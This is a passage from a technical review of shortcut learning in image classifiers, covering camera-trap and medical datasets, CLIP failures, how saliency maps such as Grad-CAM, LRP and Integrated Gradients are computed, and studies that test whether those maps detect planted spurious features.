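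Real networks are not linear, but the formula fits an otherwise puzzling result. Beery and colleagues found in *Terra Incognita* that accuracy at new cameras hardly changed as the number of training cameras rose from two to ten. If a background has 1,000 features, that increase lowers the bound only from 99.8% to 99% of *C*.

Work on bighorn sheep suggests that varied backgrounds in the training images can help a great deal when the task is narrow. Lundeberg (2025), in *Wildlife researchers train AI to better identify animal species*, describes a classifier that researchers at Oregon State University trained to recognise only bighorn sheep, using 10,000 images from a range of local environments. It identified almost 90% of images correctly, and did about as well at new sites in the region as at training sites if the training images included enough background variation. This is encouraging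 for surveys of one species in one region, but it is weaker evidence about background reliance in general, because recognising one species is easier than choosing among many, and new sites in the same region probably resemble the old ones.

### Recent results on iWildCam

Networks that start from CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, do better on iWildCam, but they also lose accuracy at new cameras. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training one CLIP network on this task. Ordinary training gave a macro F1 of 47.2 at the training cameras and 35.6 at new ones. The paper's own method, which discourages the network from adding features to those it already used for an image, gave 49.6 and 38.1. It raised both scores but left the gap between them almost unchanged, at 11.5 points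 instead of 11.6. At new cameras it beat the next best method by one point, less than the 1.6-point standard deviation of its own score across three training runs.

Network size seems to matter more. In 2023, Gao and colleagues had already reached 43.5 at new cameras by training a larger CLIP network in the ordinary way, and 45.5 with pasted backgrounds. Pasting added only 2.0 points, compared with 6.3 for their first network. The larger network may have relied less on camera-specific backgrounds, though its higher starting score may also have left less to gain.

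Morelli and colleagues also tested CLIP before training it on any camera-trap photographs. This is a useful control because every camera is new to that network. It scored 8.7 on photographs from the training cameras and 11.0 on those from the new cameras. If the second set were simply harder, CLIP should have scored lower on it. Scores this poor make the comparison weak evidence, but the test would be a good way to rule out differences in difficulty with a network that scored better without camera-trap training.

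Small differences between methods on this benchmark may be unreliable. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* reports that performance on iWildCam's validation images, which developers use to choose among versions of a classifier, correlates only weakly with performance on its test images. The version with the best validation score may therefore not be the best one for a new group of cameras.

### The same camera over time

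A background can also change without anyone moving the camera, as leaves fall and grass grows. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) followed 546 camera traps for at least six months each, dividing the time into periods of about 30 days. They used BioCLIP 2, a network that had already been trained on biological data and can classify more than 800,000 species by name, and gave it a list of the species expected at each camera. Without training on a camera's own photographs, it was more than 90% accurate at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% accurate at 162.

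For 20 cameras chosen to span the range of accuracies, the researchers then trained the network on all of a camera's photographs up to a certain date and tested it on that camera's photographs from the following period. This training lowered average accuracy from 75.8% to 53.2%.

Jeon and colleagues count changing backgrounds among the causes. However, they also trained networks on photographs from every period and tested them on other photographs from the same periods, which largely removes the effect of time. At 214 of the 546 cameras, these networks still did worse than the original. The researchers attribute this to unequal numbers of photographs per species. On average, the two most common species supplied about 71% of a camera's photographs, while some others had only a few dozen. The test sets contained equal numbers of each species, so a network that favoured the common ones would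 score badly whether or not the background changed.

A different training recipe removed much of the harm. It used a loss that corrects for unequal class sizes and trained only a small set of added weights. Average accuracy in the following period rose to 82.2%. The same recipe reached 90.4% when the training photographs came from every period. Jeon and colleagues attribute the remaining difference mainly to change over time. That is plausible, but the second network also trained on more photographs, and both the animals in front of a camera and the vegetation change with the season.

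### New hospitals and groups of similar patients

Testing a medical classifier at a new hospital is like testing a wildlife classifier on a new camera. The pneumonia classifier that Geirhos and colleagues describe, which could identify a hospital by its metal token, comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without. About 34% of the X-rays from one hospital system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another, so ranking X-rays only by hospital system gave an AUC of 0.861 on the two combined. A network trained on both reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but only 0.815 at a third.

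That drop alone could have come from different patients or different equipment. Zech and colleagues therefore resampled the training data so that the two systems had either equal pneumonia rates or rates that differed tenfold. Training on the tenfold difference improved performance on new X-rays from the same two systems, but not on X-rays from the third. This is much stronger evidence than the drop because, as in the pasting experiment, the researchers changed only one thing, in this case the correlation between hospital and disease. They did not have to edit any X-rays to do it.

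Researchers at the University of Warwick used another approach that does not need a new hospital. They studied networks that predict molecular features of a tumour from microscope images, using more than 8,000 patient samples from four types of cancer, as Technology Networks reported in *AI Cancer Tools Risk "Shortcut Learning"* (2026). For example, a mutation in the gene BRAF often occurs together with microsatellite instability, a build-up of errors in short repeated stretches of DNA, so a network could predict the mutation by recognising the instability. To test for such shortcuts, the researchers measured accuracy within groups of similar patients, such as those whose tumours all had the instability. Within that group, a network that relied only on the instability could not separate patients with the mutation from those without it. Accuracy fell substantially within these groups.

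Unlike testing at a new hospital, testing within groups ties the drop in accuracy to a named feature. But the feature must already be in the patients' records, and the drop can have other causes. Patients in one group resemble each other in many ways, and high-grade tumours may be harder to tell apart, even for a network that uses the right signal. The Warwick researchers also compared the networks with predictions from tumour grade alone, which pathologists already record, so any hospital could repeat the comparison. For some tasks, the networks were just over 80% accurate, while grade alone gave about 75%.

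G-AUDIT, a tool that Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues present in *Detecting dataset bias in medical AI* (2026), lets researchers check a dataset for possible shortcuts before they train a classifier. It estimates how much each recorded attribute, such as the hospital or the scanner, reveals about the label and how easily an algorithm can recover that attribute from the data. An attribute that scores high on both is a possible shortcut. In the pneumonia study, the hospital would have scored high on both, since the pneumonia rate differed greatly between hospitals and a network could identify the hospital almost perfectly from the X-rays. A high score shows only that a classifier could rely on the attribute, and the audit cannot detect shortcuts based on attributes that nobody recorded.

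### Vision-language models in unusual settings

A vision-language model such as CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with a short description of each class, so it doesn't need to be trained for the task on labelled photographs from particular cameras or hospitals. Photographers' habits still affect its training data, however, and in early tests unusual backgrounds lowered its accuracy. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds over water and 70.1% over land. For landbirds, its accuracy was 99.1% over land and 90.5% over water. These pictures came from the Waterbirds dataset, which was made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so the birds themselves could not differ much between the two settings.

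In another early test, CLIP had to tell spiders from crabs. Its accuracy on spiders photographed against a beach was about 42%, according to *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024). Guessing would give 50%, and poor image quality should push accuracy towards that level, not below it, so this result suggests that the beach made CLIP more likely to answer "crab".

In 2024, Wang and colleagues studied the question with CounterAnimal, a dataset of ordinary wildlife photographs. According to *SwordBench* (2026), it covers 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share their sightings, with each animal's photographs divided into those with common backgrounds and those with uncommon ones. CLIP models did reasonably well on the photographs with common backgrounds and significantly worse on the others, which Wang and colleagues took as a sign that the models relied partly on the background.

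*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) objects that background reliance cannot be the only reason for the gap. The objection is reasonable, because animals photographed in unusual places, like the foxes on grass, may differ from the rest in more than their background.

Later tests also found causes of error besides an animal's surroundings. *From What to How* (2025) identified more than 220 failures of CLIP models on ImageNet classes and sorted them into four kinds, caused by spurious visual features, names with two meanings such as "crane", compound names such as "Egyptian cat", and writing in the image. CLIP models were more robust to spurious features than linear classifiers, but much worse with ambiguous names and written words. Larger models did better overall. A low score for cranes on a building site might therefore be due to the ambiguous name as much as the background.

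*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) deals with part of this problem by generating the backgrounds. Its benchmark places each of 33 classes, from African elephants to submarines, in the same settings, including water, snow, forest, desert and indoor rooms. Since every class appears in every setting, a difference in accuracy between snow and forest cannot come from a different mix of classes. The image generator may still add artifacts of its own.

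## Saliency maps: how they are computed and what they have revealed

A saliency map scores each pixel or region of an image for its importance to one class. People usually view the scores as colours laid over the photograph. If the map for "fox" is brightest on the snow, the classifier may be relying on the snow. Making a map requires only the trained classifier and one image. Testing the classifier at a new site requires labelled photographs from that site, and a drop in accuracy there rarely identifies the feature responsible. The common methods for computing saliency maps do not all measure the same kind of importance.

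### Maps from gradients

Let f(x) be the score of one class for an image x, and let x<sub>p</sub> be the value of pixel *p*. The simplest map shows the size of the gradient at each pixel:

$$S_p=\left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_p}\right|$$

A colour pixel has three such gradients, which Lapuschkin and colleagues combine by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The resulting maps tend to look speckled because the gradient can differ sharply between neighbouring pixels and between two images that look identical to a person.

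SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by adding random noise to the image *n* times and averaging the gradients:

$$S_p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_i)}{\partial x_p}$$

Each ε<sub>i</sub> is a fresh set of small random numbers, one per pixel value. The result still describes only small changes to the photograph.

Integrated Gradients measures a large change. It starts from a baseline image x′, often a black one, and gradually fades in the photograph, adding up the gradients on the way:

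$$S_p=(x_p-x'_p)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_p}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, a program averages the gradient at a few dozen points along this path. The pixel scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference in class score.

Suppose snow raises the fox score in proportion to its area, up to 3 points when it covers a third of the picture, and any further snow adds nothing. In a picture that is two-thirds snow, the gradient for snow is zero, but Integrated Gradients gives it 3 points if the baseline has no snow. The scores depend heavily on the baseline. With a black baseline, x<sub>p</sub> − x′<sub>p</sub> is zero for every black pixel, so the black parts of an animal get a score of zero even if the classifier depends on them.

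Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. In a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, each late unit produces a feature map, a small grid of numbers that records how strongly the unit responds at each place in the image. Let A<sup>j</sup><sub>uv</sub> be the response of unit *j* at row *u* and column *v*. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all *Z* positions to get one weight per unit, adds up the weighted feature maps, and sets negative totals to zero:

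$$\alpha_j=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^j_{uv}},\qquad S_{uv}=\max\Big(0,\sum_j\alpha_jA^j_{uv}\Big)$$

In ResNet-50, the output φ<sub>j</sub> in the class score formula is the average of unit *j*'s feature map, so α<sub>j</sub> is the class weight w<sub>kj</sub> divided by the number of positions. A snow unit with a large positive weight for "fox" therefore adds to the saliency map wherever there is snow. For an image 224 pixels wide, the map is a 7-by-7 grid in which each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a fox's ear and the snow behind it can share a cell. Setting negative totals to zero hides any region that counts against the class.

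### Layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the class score by working back from the output one layer at a time. If unit *j* has relevance R<sub>j</sub>, each unit *i* in the layer below receives a share in proportion to its contribution z<sub>ij</sub>, which is typically its output multiplied by the weight of the connection:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

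Each step preserves the total relevance, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the class score. Variants of the rule can give quite different maps. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and −1. The rule above gives them 3 and −1, while a common variant that counts only positive contributions gives them 2 and 0. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) used one rule near the output, another in the middle layers and a third near the input.

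Occlusion does not require access to the inside of the network. A program covers a region *r*, often with a grey patch, runs the altered image x<sup>(r)</sup> through the classifier, and records the drop in score:

$$S_r=f(x)-f\big(x^{(r)}\big)$$

A newer version hides many randomly chosen parts of the image at once. According to *BOREx* (2022), masks that hide connected patches work better than masks that hide scattered dots, because the neighbours of an important pixel are often important too. A pixel's saliency is the average score when it is visible minus the average score when it is hidden. This difference is close to zero for an irrelevant pixel.

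Occlusion can miss a feature that appears in more than one place. In the picture that is two-thirds white, covering a tenth of the image leaves more than enough snow for the full 3 points, so no single patch of that size would get a high score. The grey patch may also affect the classifier's score, because grey squares are rare in training images. In-filling methods are meant to avoid this by replacing the region with plausible content.

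### A worked example with snow and a fox

The differences between these methods are easier to see in a classifier with only two inputs. Its fox score is 3*s* + *c*, where *s* is 1 if the photograph contains snow, *c* is 1 if it contains a fox, and each is otherwise 0. The table below gives the saliency of snow for two photographs that both contain a fox.

| Method | Snow present (fox score 4) | Snow absent (fox score 1) |
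|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 0 |
| Occlusion, setting *s* to 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Occlusion, setting *s* to an average of 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

The first three methods all give the fox a saliency of 1. SmoothGrad gives the same result as the gradient in this example. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same result as gradient times input, and so does LRP.

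The gradient measures how fast the classifier's score would rise with more snow. Gradient times input measures how much the snow in this photograph added to the score, which is zero if there is no snow. Occlusion with an average value compares the photograph with a typical one, so the absence of snow gets a negative attribution.

This classifier relies on snow equally in both photographs, because replacing snow with grass, or grass with snow, changes the score by 3. Only the gradient shows this in both, and only because the effect of snow never levels off here, unlike in the earlier example.

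Lapuschkin and colleagues saw a similar difference in a network that played Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The LRP maps were brightest on the ball, while the gradient maps were brightest around it. The researchers interpreted these surrounding areas as the places where the ball's presence would have changed the network's output most.

Most of these methods assign no importance to snow in a photograph without snow, so someone who looked only at maps of foxes on grass could conclude that the classifier was sound. Delzer and Bender warn of this problem with LRP and point out that someone who doesn't know where the spurious feature occurs would have to examine many maps before ruling it out.

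### The horse photographs in PASCAL VOC

Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP maps to discover the source tags on horse photographs described earlier. The photographs come from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 images that researchers had used for years to compare classifiers. The Fisher vector classifier and the neural network recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 80.5 and 81.6 out of 100. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with horses above pictures without them.

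But the maps differed. The neural network's were brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were often brightest in the lower left corner, on the source tag. As described earlier, adding or removing the tag changed the Fisher vector classifier's decision, which confirmed that it relied on the tag, as the maps had suggested. Removing the tag from a horse picture also removed the high relevance in that corner of the map and left the rest unchanged.

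The same classifier recognised boats mainly by the water in the lower part of the picture. The boats often had negative relevance because they hid some of the water, and in a photograph of a shipwreck on land, the map showed strong evidence against "boat". Lapuschkin and colleagues suspect that the classifier's design encouraged such rules. It described each picture both as a whole and in seven areas, such as the lower left quarter, so it could easily give extra weight to a pattern that always appeared in the same place.

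*How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) found the horse tag again, using a version of LRP that produces a range of relevance values for each pixel to reflect uncertainty about the network's weights. The tag still had high relevance at the 5th percentile of that range. This suggests that its importance did not depend on one particular set of weights, and that a neural network can learn the tag too.

### Spectral Relevance Analysis

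The horse tag was visible in a corner, but a large collection has too many images for anyone to study the map for each one. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups the maps for one class so that a person can inspect a few from each group.

First, a program computes an LRP map for every image in the class and shrinks the maps to a common size, such as 20 by 20. It then links each map to the few others that resemble it most. Let w<sub>ij</sub> be 1 if maps *i* and *j* are linked and 0 if they are not, and let *D* be the diagonal matrix that records how many links each map has. The program computes the eigenvalues of *L* = *D* − *W*, known as the graph Laplacian. For any list of numbers *v*, one for each map,

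$$v^{\top}Lv=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}(v_i-v_j)^2$$

This is zero only if linked maps always have the same number. If the maps form four groups with no links between them, there are four independent ways to assign the numbers, one for each group, so four eigenvalues are zero. Real groups usually have a few links between them, which makes the first four eigenvalues small but not zero. A jump before the fifth then indicates four groups.

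SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's saliency maps for horse images. Maps in one group highlighted a horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition. The remaining two groups highlighted the source tag, one in portrait-format images and the other in landscape-format images. The neural network's maps for horse images formed a single group.

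Using SpRAy, the researchers also found a group of aeroplane pictures in which the relevance was on padding at the top and bottom. They had missed this when they looked through maps for all 20 classes by eye. The neural network accepted only square images, so they had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels along its edge. In these aeroplane pictures, the padding usually continued a plain blue sky.

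### What clustering found in ImageNet

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, too many for a person to examine the eigenvalues of each. Anders and colleagues therefore added a score for ranking the classes by how clearly their maps fall into separate groups. The score compares the spread between groups with the spread within them and averages the result over several ways of forming the groups. They applied it to VGG-16, a widely used network.

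Several of the groups Anders and colleagues inspected had an obvious spurious feature. Some pictures of garbage trucks had the same watermark, and some pictures of cartons had Chinese characters across the middle. For "stole", a kind of shawl, one group had high relevance on the heads of shop mannequins. Part of the "laptop" class consisted of one computer-drawn lid, always seen from the same angle, with different patterns printed on it. They also mention coloured plasters in a dataset of skin-lesion photographs and shirt collars in a dataset of faces.

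To check the ranking, the researchers looked for suspected spurious features in the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest-scoring classes and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, a higher score strongly indicated a suspicious feature. In the other two sets, the score predicted suspicious features little better than chance, and even the lowest-scoring classes occasionally had spurious features. These results depend on the researchers' visual judgement of what counted as spurious.

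In the class "swimming trunks", the two most distinct groups contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks, so a distinct group does not always indicate a problem. The third group contained pictures of men's bare upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but are not part of them.

A watermark that is bright on a saliency map may still have little effect on the classifier's decisions. Anders and colleagues pasted several of the suspected features onto every test picture from 100 classes. Accuracy collapsed when they added the cutting pattern from pictures of jigsaw puzzles but, to their surprise, hardly changed when they added the garbage-truck watermark. This is a demanding test, because the watermark could lower accuracy only by outweighing the evidence for the correct class. It might still have raised the "garbage truck" score or helped the network recognize a truck in an unclear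 picture.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes a saliency map for the "safe" class in ImageNet that highlighted a horizontal band across the middle of the picture, where there was a watermark. The researchers then switched off, one after another, the 20 most relevant filters (groups of units that detect the same pattern in different places) that responded to the watermark. The filters helped the network recognise safes, but it could usually do so without them. The network also used these filters to recognise several other classes, in some cases legitimately, so removing them could make it worse at recognising those classes.

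SpRAy works best when the spurious feature is simple and fairly common. Delzer and Bender report that it struggles with complex features and very unequal groups. In one of their tests, a network classified hair colour in portraits, and the spurious feature was the person's gender. A network can recognise gender from beards, make-up, the shape of the chin and much else, so the relevance falls in different places in different pictures and the maps do not form clean clusters.

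### Measuring how much saliency falls on the animal

If someone has outlined the animal in each photograph, a program can compare the map with the outline and summarise thousands of maps in one number. Let m<sub>p</sub> be 1 for pixels on the animal and 0 elsewhere. The share of saliency on the animal is

$$\frac{\sum_p m_pS_p}{\sum_p S_p}$$

*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) calls this saliency precision and computes it for Grad-CAM maps. It also reports that the difference in average saliency between object pixels and background pixels was useful for finding spurious backgrounds automatically.

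The share of saliency that falls on the animal means little without knowing how much of the picture the animal fills. If the animal fills 10% of the picture, a map that gave every pixel the same score would put 10% of its saliency on the animal. If the actual share is 40%, the average pixel on the animal scores six times as much as the average background pixel, even though most of the saliency is on the background.

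Lapuschkin and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the average relevance outside the object's box by the average inside it, counting only pixels with positive relevance. A high ratio suggests that the classifier depends on context. For most classes, the ratio was much lower for the neural network than for the Fisher vector classifier. The exceptions included chairs, sofas and dining tables, which often appear together in pictures of living rooms. The neural network's ratio was also low for aeroplanes, even though the network used the padding in some of those pictures. An average over a class can hide a rule that the classifier applies to only a few images.

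Researchers also use the share of saliency that falls on the outlined area to judge the maps themselves, which makes the share harder to interpret. *Hierarchical Dynamic Masks for Visual Explanation of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that 57.97% of the saliency in its maps fell on the bird in one collection of photographs, and 32.81% fell on the outlined area in a collection of retinal images. It presents these figures as evidence that its method removes irrelevant noise, but they support that conclusion only if the classifiers used the outlined areas. If a classifier recognised ducks by the water, an accurate map should put most of its saliency on the water and little on the bird.

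Noise in a saliency map can also make a classifier that relies on the object look as if it relies on the background. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) points out that this noise often falls on the background. The paper also reports that, in 100 images, blocking the network's internal responses to the object affected the decision much more than blocking its responses to the background. Even with a perfect map, the share would count a spurious feature on the animal, such as a numbered ear tag, as part of the animal. The next section covers tests of whether saliency maps can be trusted at all.

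### Location without meaning

A saliency map shows where the important pixels are, but not which property of those pixels matters. If the map for a picture of a fox is bright across the snow, the classifier may be responding to the white colour, the smooth texture or something more specific to snow, and the map could look the same in each case. These possibilities lead to different mistakes. The classifier might mistake a badger for a fox on pale sand if it responds to white, or beside a calm lake if it responds to smoothness.

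In Delzer and Bender's portraits of smiling and unsmiling people, every image had a watermark in the same corner, but the mark was usually bolder on the smiling ones. The saliency maps highlighted the corner but did not show that the useful cue was the mark's boldness. Features that cover the whole image are even harder to recognise from a map. Delzer and Bender give the example of a colour cast and a background texture, which occupy the same pixels. Clustering relevance scores from a deeper layer can sometimes separate the two, but people cannot read those scores as a picture, so they have to work out what the images in each cluster have in common by looking at them.

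Lapuschkin and colleagues changed the padding around aeroplane pictures to find out what the network was responding to. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score most, a single random colour lowered it less, and sky blue lowered it least. In pictures without an aeroplane, plain padding raised the aeroplane score more at the top and bottom than at the sides. The network was therefore responding to the padding's smoothness, colour and position, but the saliency maps had shown only its position.

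## Tests of saliency maps with planted spurious features

Researchers found the horse tag and the aeroplane padding using saliency maps, but these finds don't show how often maps miss a spurious feature or highlight a harmless one. Measuring that requires classifiers whose spurious features are already known. Researchers usually plant a feature in the training images of one class, train a classifier, and add the feature to new images to confirm that the classifier relies on it. They then check whether saliency maps highlight the feature, or whether people who see the maps notice it. Classifiers trained without the feature serve as controls.

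### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known example is a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin made it a bad classifier on purpose, to find out whether people would notice. They trained it on only 20 photographs, which they picked by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it output "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. Later papers, including Delzer and Bender's, nevertheless list it beside accidental discoveries such as the horse tag.

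The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, which were all correct except those for a wolf without snow and a husky on snow. They then saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one image and displays the regions that most supported the prediction.

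| Students who | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is good evidence that explanations can draw attention to a visible cue. However, no group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the two mistakes for longer. No one rated a reliable classifier either, so the explanations might have lowered trust in that as well.

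*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) returned to huskies and wolves with 242 participants. It used a stricter measure, which required participants to predict the classifier's output on seven new photographs after seeing five examples. The paper reports that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions, and suggests that a wrong explanation is worse than none.

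### Networks with random weights

A saliency map should at least depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting from the last layer, and recomputing the maps. In another test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the weights did. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a gradient variant that discards negative values during the backward pass, hardly changed when the researchers randomised the upper layers.

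Passing this test is a minimal requirement, because a network with random weights can't recognise anything. Planted features allow a harder comparison between two working networks, only one of which relies on the feature.

### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made this comparison with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm that a classifier relied on the feature, they added it to images that the classifier did not assign to that class and counted how many switched to that class. They called a classifier "spurious" if more than 85% switched, and "normal" if fewer than 10% did for every feature and class.

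They scored each map by its visual similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the average scores for images with a tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays, classifier relies on tag | Hand X-rays, classifier ignores tag | Dogs, classifier relies on tag | Dogs, classifier ignores tag |
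|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Every method highlighted the tag when the classifier relied on it, but also highlighted it considerably when the classifier ignored it. For dogs, the gradient maps matched the tag slightly better when the classifier ignored it. Guided Backpropagation had the highest scores in both cases, which fits its failure in the random-weight test. With the blurred background, all the methods were poor at indicating reliance, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

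To imitate a user who doesn't know about the tag, Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two classifiers' maps on images without it. They concluded that the maps would not alert anyone to the problem. But by their own scale, three of the four methods produced only weakly similar maps for hand X-rays, with scores of 0.35 to 0.39. Even so, a user would have no normal classifier to compare with, and two separately trained networks may have different maps for many reasons.

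The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told one of two groups about possible spurious features. For a classifier that relied on a planted feature, the median rating without explanations was 4 in both groups. With SmoothGrad maps, it was 3 in both. The only median below the midpoint was a 2, from informed participants who used TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user defines in advance.

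SmoothGrad had some effect. Uninformed participants gave a normal classifier a median rating of 4 and the defective one a 3, though a 3 is not a rejection. This result differs greatly from the husky study's, perhaps because the students there saw two mistakes that both suggested the classifier relied on snow.

### Comparing a suspect network with twelve normal ones

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, allowed for ordinary variation between networks. They trained 12 normal ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random starting point, and compared them with 24 abnormal ones. For each image and method, they computed the anomaly score

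$$A=\frac{\text{average distance from the suspect network's map to the 12 normal maps}}{\text{average distance between the normal maps}}$$

A method counted as detecting an abnormal network if that network's average score over 50 ordinary test images was higher than every normal network's. For four of the abnormal networks, the researchers printed the class number in the bottom right corner of 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the training images. Integrated Gradients detected all four, Guided Backpropagation two and Grad-CAM one. With the main distance measure, no method detected the networks trained without one of the classes or those trained on photographs with blurred faces.

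The researchers also compared pairs of images, one with a printed number and one without, to test whether the anomaly score was higher for the image with the number. With Integrated Gradients, it was higher in 77% to 85% of pairs for three of the networks, but in only 42% for the network trained with a number on every image. With Grad-CAM, it was higher in 53% to 55% of pairs, which is about chance. Yet both methods, and Guided Backpropagation, were correct at least 94% of the time for images containing a backdoor trigger, a pattern of altered pixels that an attacker has trained a network to respond to.

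The success of Integrated Gradients suggests that even maps of ordinary images can show traces of a shortcut. But someone checking a wildlife classifier won't have 12 clean copies of it for comparison. Denain and Steinhardt deliberately made their tests easy, and argue that failing them is strong evidence against a method but passing proves little.

### Subtracting a disturbance

A classifier can have good reason to use part of an image that contains no information about the class on its own. Suppose that the brightness of a patch of fur, x<sub>1</sub>, depends on the animal and the light, while the brightness of the ground beside it, x<sub>2</sub>, depends only on the light. Let *s* be +1 for a fox and −1 for a badger, and let *d* be +1 in bright light and −1 in dim light, each equally common for both animals. Then

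$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d$$

| Animal and light | Fur x<sub>1</sub> | Ground x<sub>2</sub> | x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox, bright | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fox, dim | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Badger, bright | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Badger, dim | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A classifier that uses only the ground is right half the time, no better than guessing. One that uses only the fur is right at most 75% of the time, because a value of 0 could mean either animal. Subtracting the ground from the fur leaves exactly *s*, so a classifier with weights of 1 on the fur and −1 on the ground is always right. The ground gets as much weight as the fur, although its brightness is uncorrelated with the species. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor.

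A gradient map gives both patches a saliency of 1. The map is accurate, because brightening the ground while leaving the fur alone would change the score, so the classifier relies on the ground by the definition used here. But the ground is not a spurious feature, because it isn't correlated with either class, and the classifier stays accurate at a site where the light is nearly always dim. Removing the ground to correct the classifier would reduce its accuracy from 100% to 75%.

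Background pixels in photographs can easily act as suppressors, because neighbouring pixels share the same light. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) uses a benchmark with deliberately created suppressors. The benchmark's images contain T-shaped or L-shaped blocks on a background of random noise. Smoothing the noise makes the background under a block correlate with the background beside it, so a classifier can use the visible background to subtract the noise from the block.

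### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Suppressors are one possible reason why a saliency map highlights something other than the object. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) compared several such reasons in *Feature salience*, using 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They placed a pale, translucent watermark over part of some pictures. They trained "confounded" networks with the watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, "balanced" networks with it on half the pictures of each class, and "watermark-free" networks on the original pictures. They trained 25 networks of each kind, using five random divisions of the data and five random starting points.

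The table shows the average AUC, the measure used in the pneumonia study, multiplied by 100.

| Network | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each class | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Watermark-free | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The confounded networks lost 13 points when the watermark no longer matched the class, while the balanced networks lost almost nothing. To help people find shortcuts, saliency maps should look different for these two kinds of network.

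Clark and colleagues prepared every test picture with and without the watermark and computed maps by five methods: Integrated Gradients, two variants of LRP, Gradient SHAP (a relative of Integrated Gradients) and an older method, Deconvolution. They divided the average importance of a pixel in the watermark area by the average for the whole picture, ignoring whether the importance was positive or negative. The watermark covered 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, or 12%, so a ratio of 2 means the area received 24% of the total importance.

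The explanations predict different ratios for the three kinds of network. If importance depends on whether a feature was informative in training, the ratio should be high mainly for the confounded networks. If importance depends on suppression, the ratio should be clearly higher for the balanced networks than for the watermark-free ones. If unfamiliar features are assigned high importance, only the watermark-free networks should have a high ratio. If importance depends on how much a feature stands out in the picture, the ratio should be high for all three.

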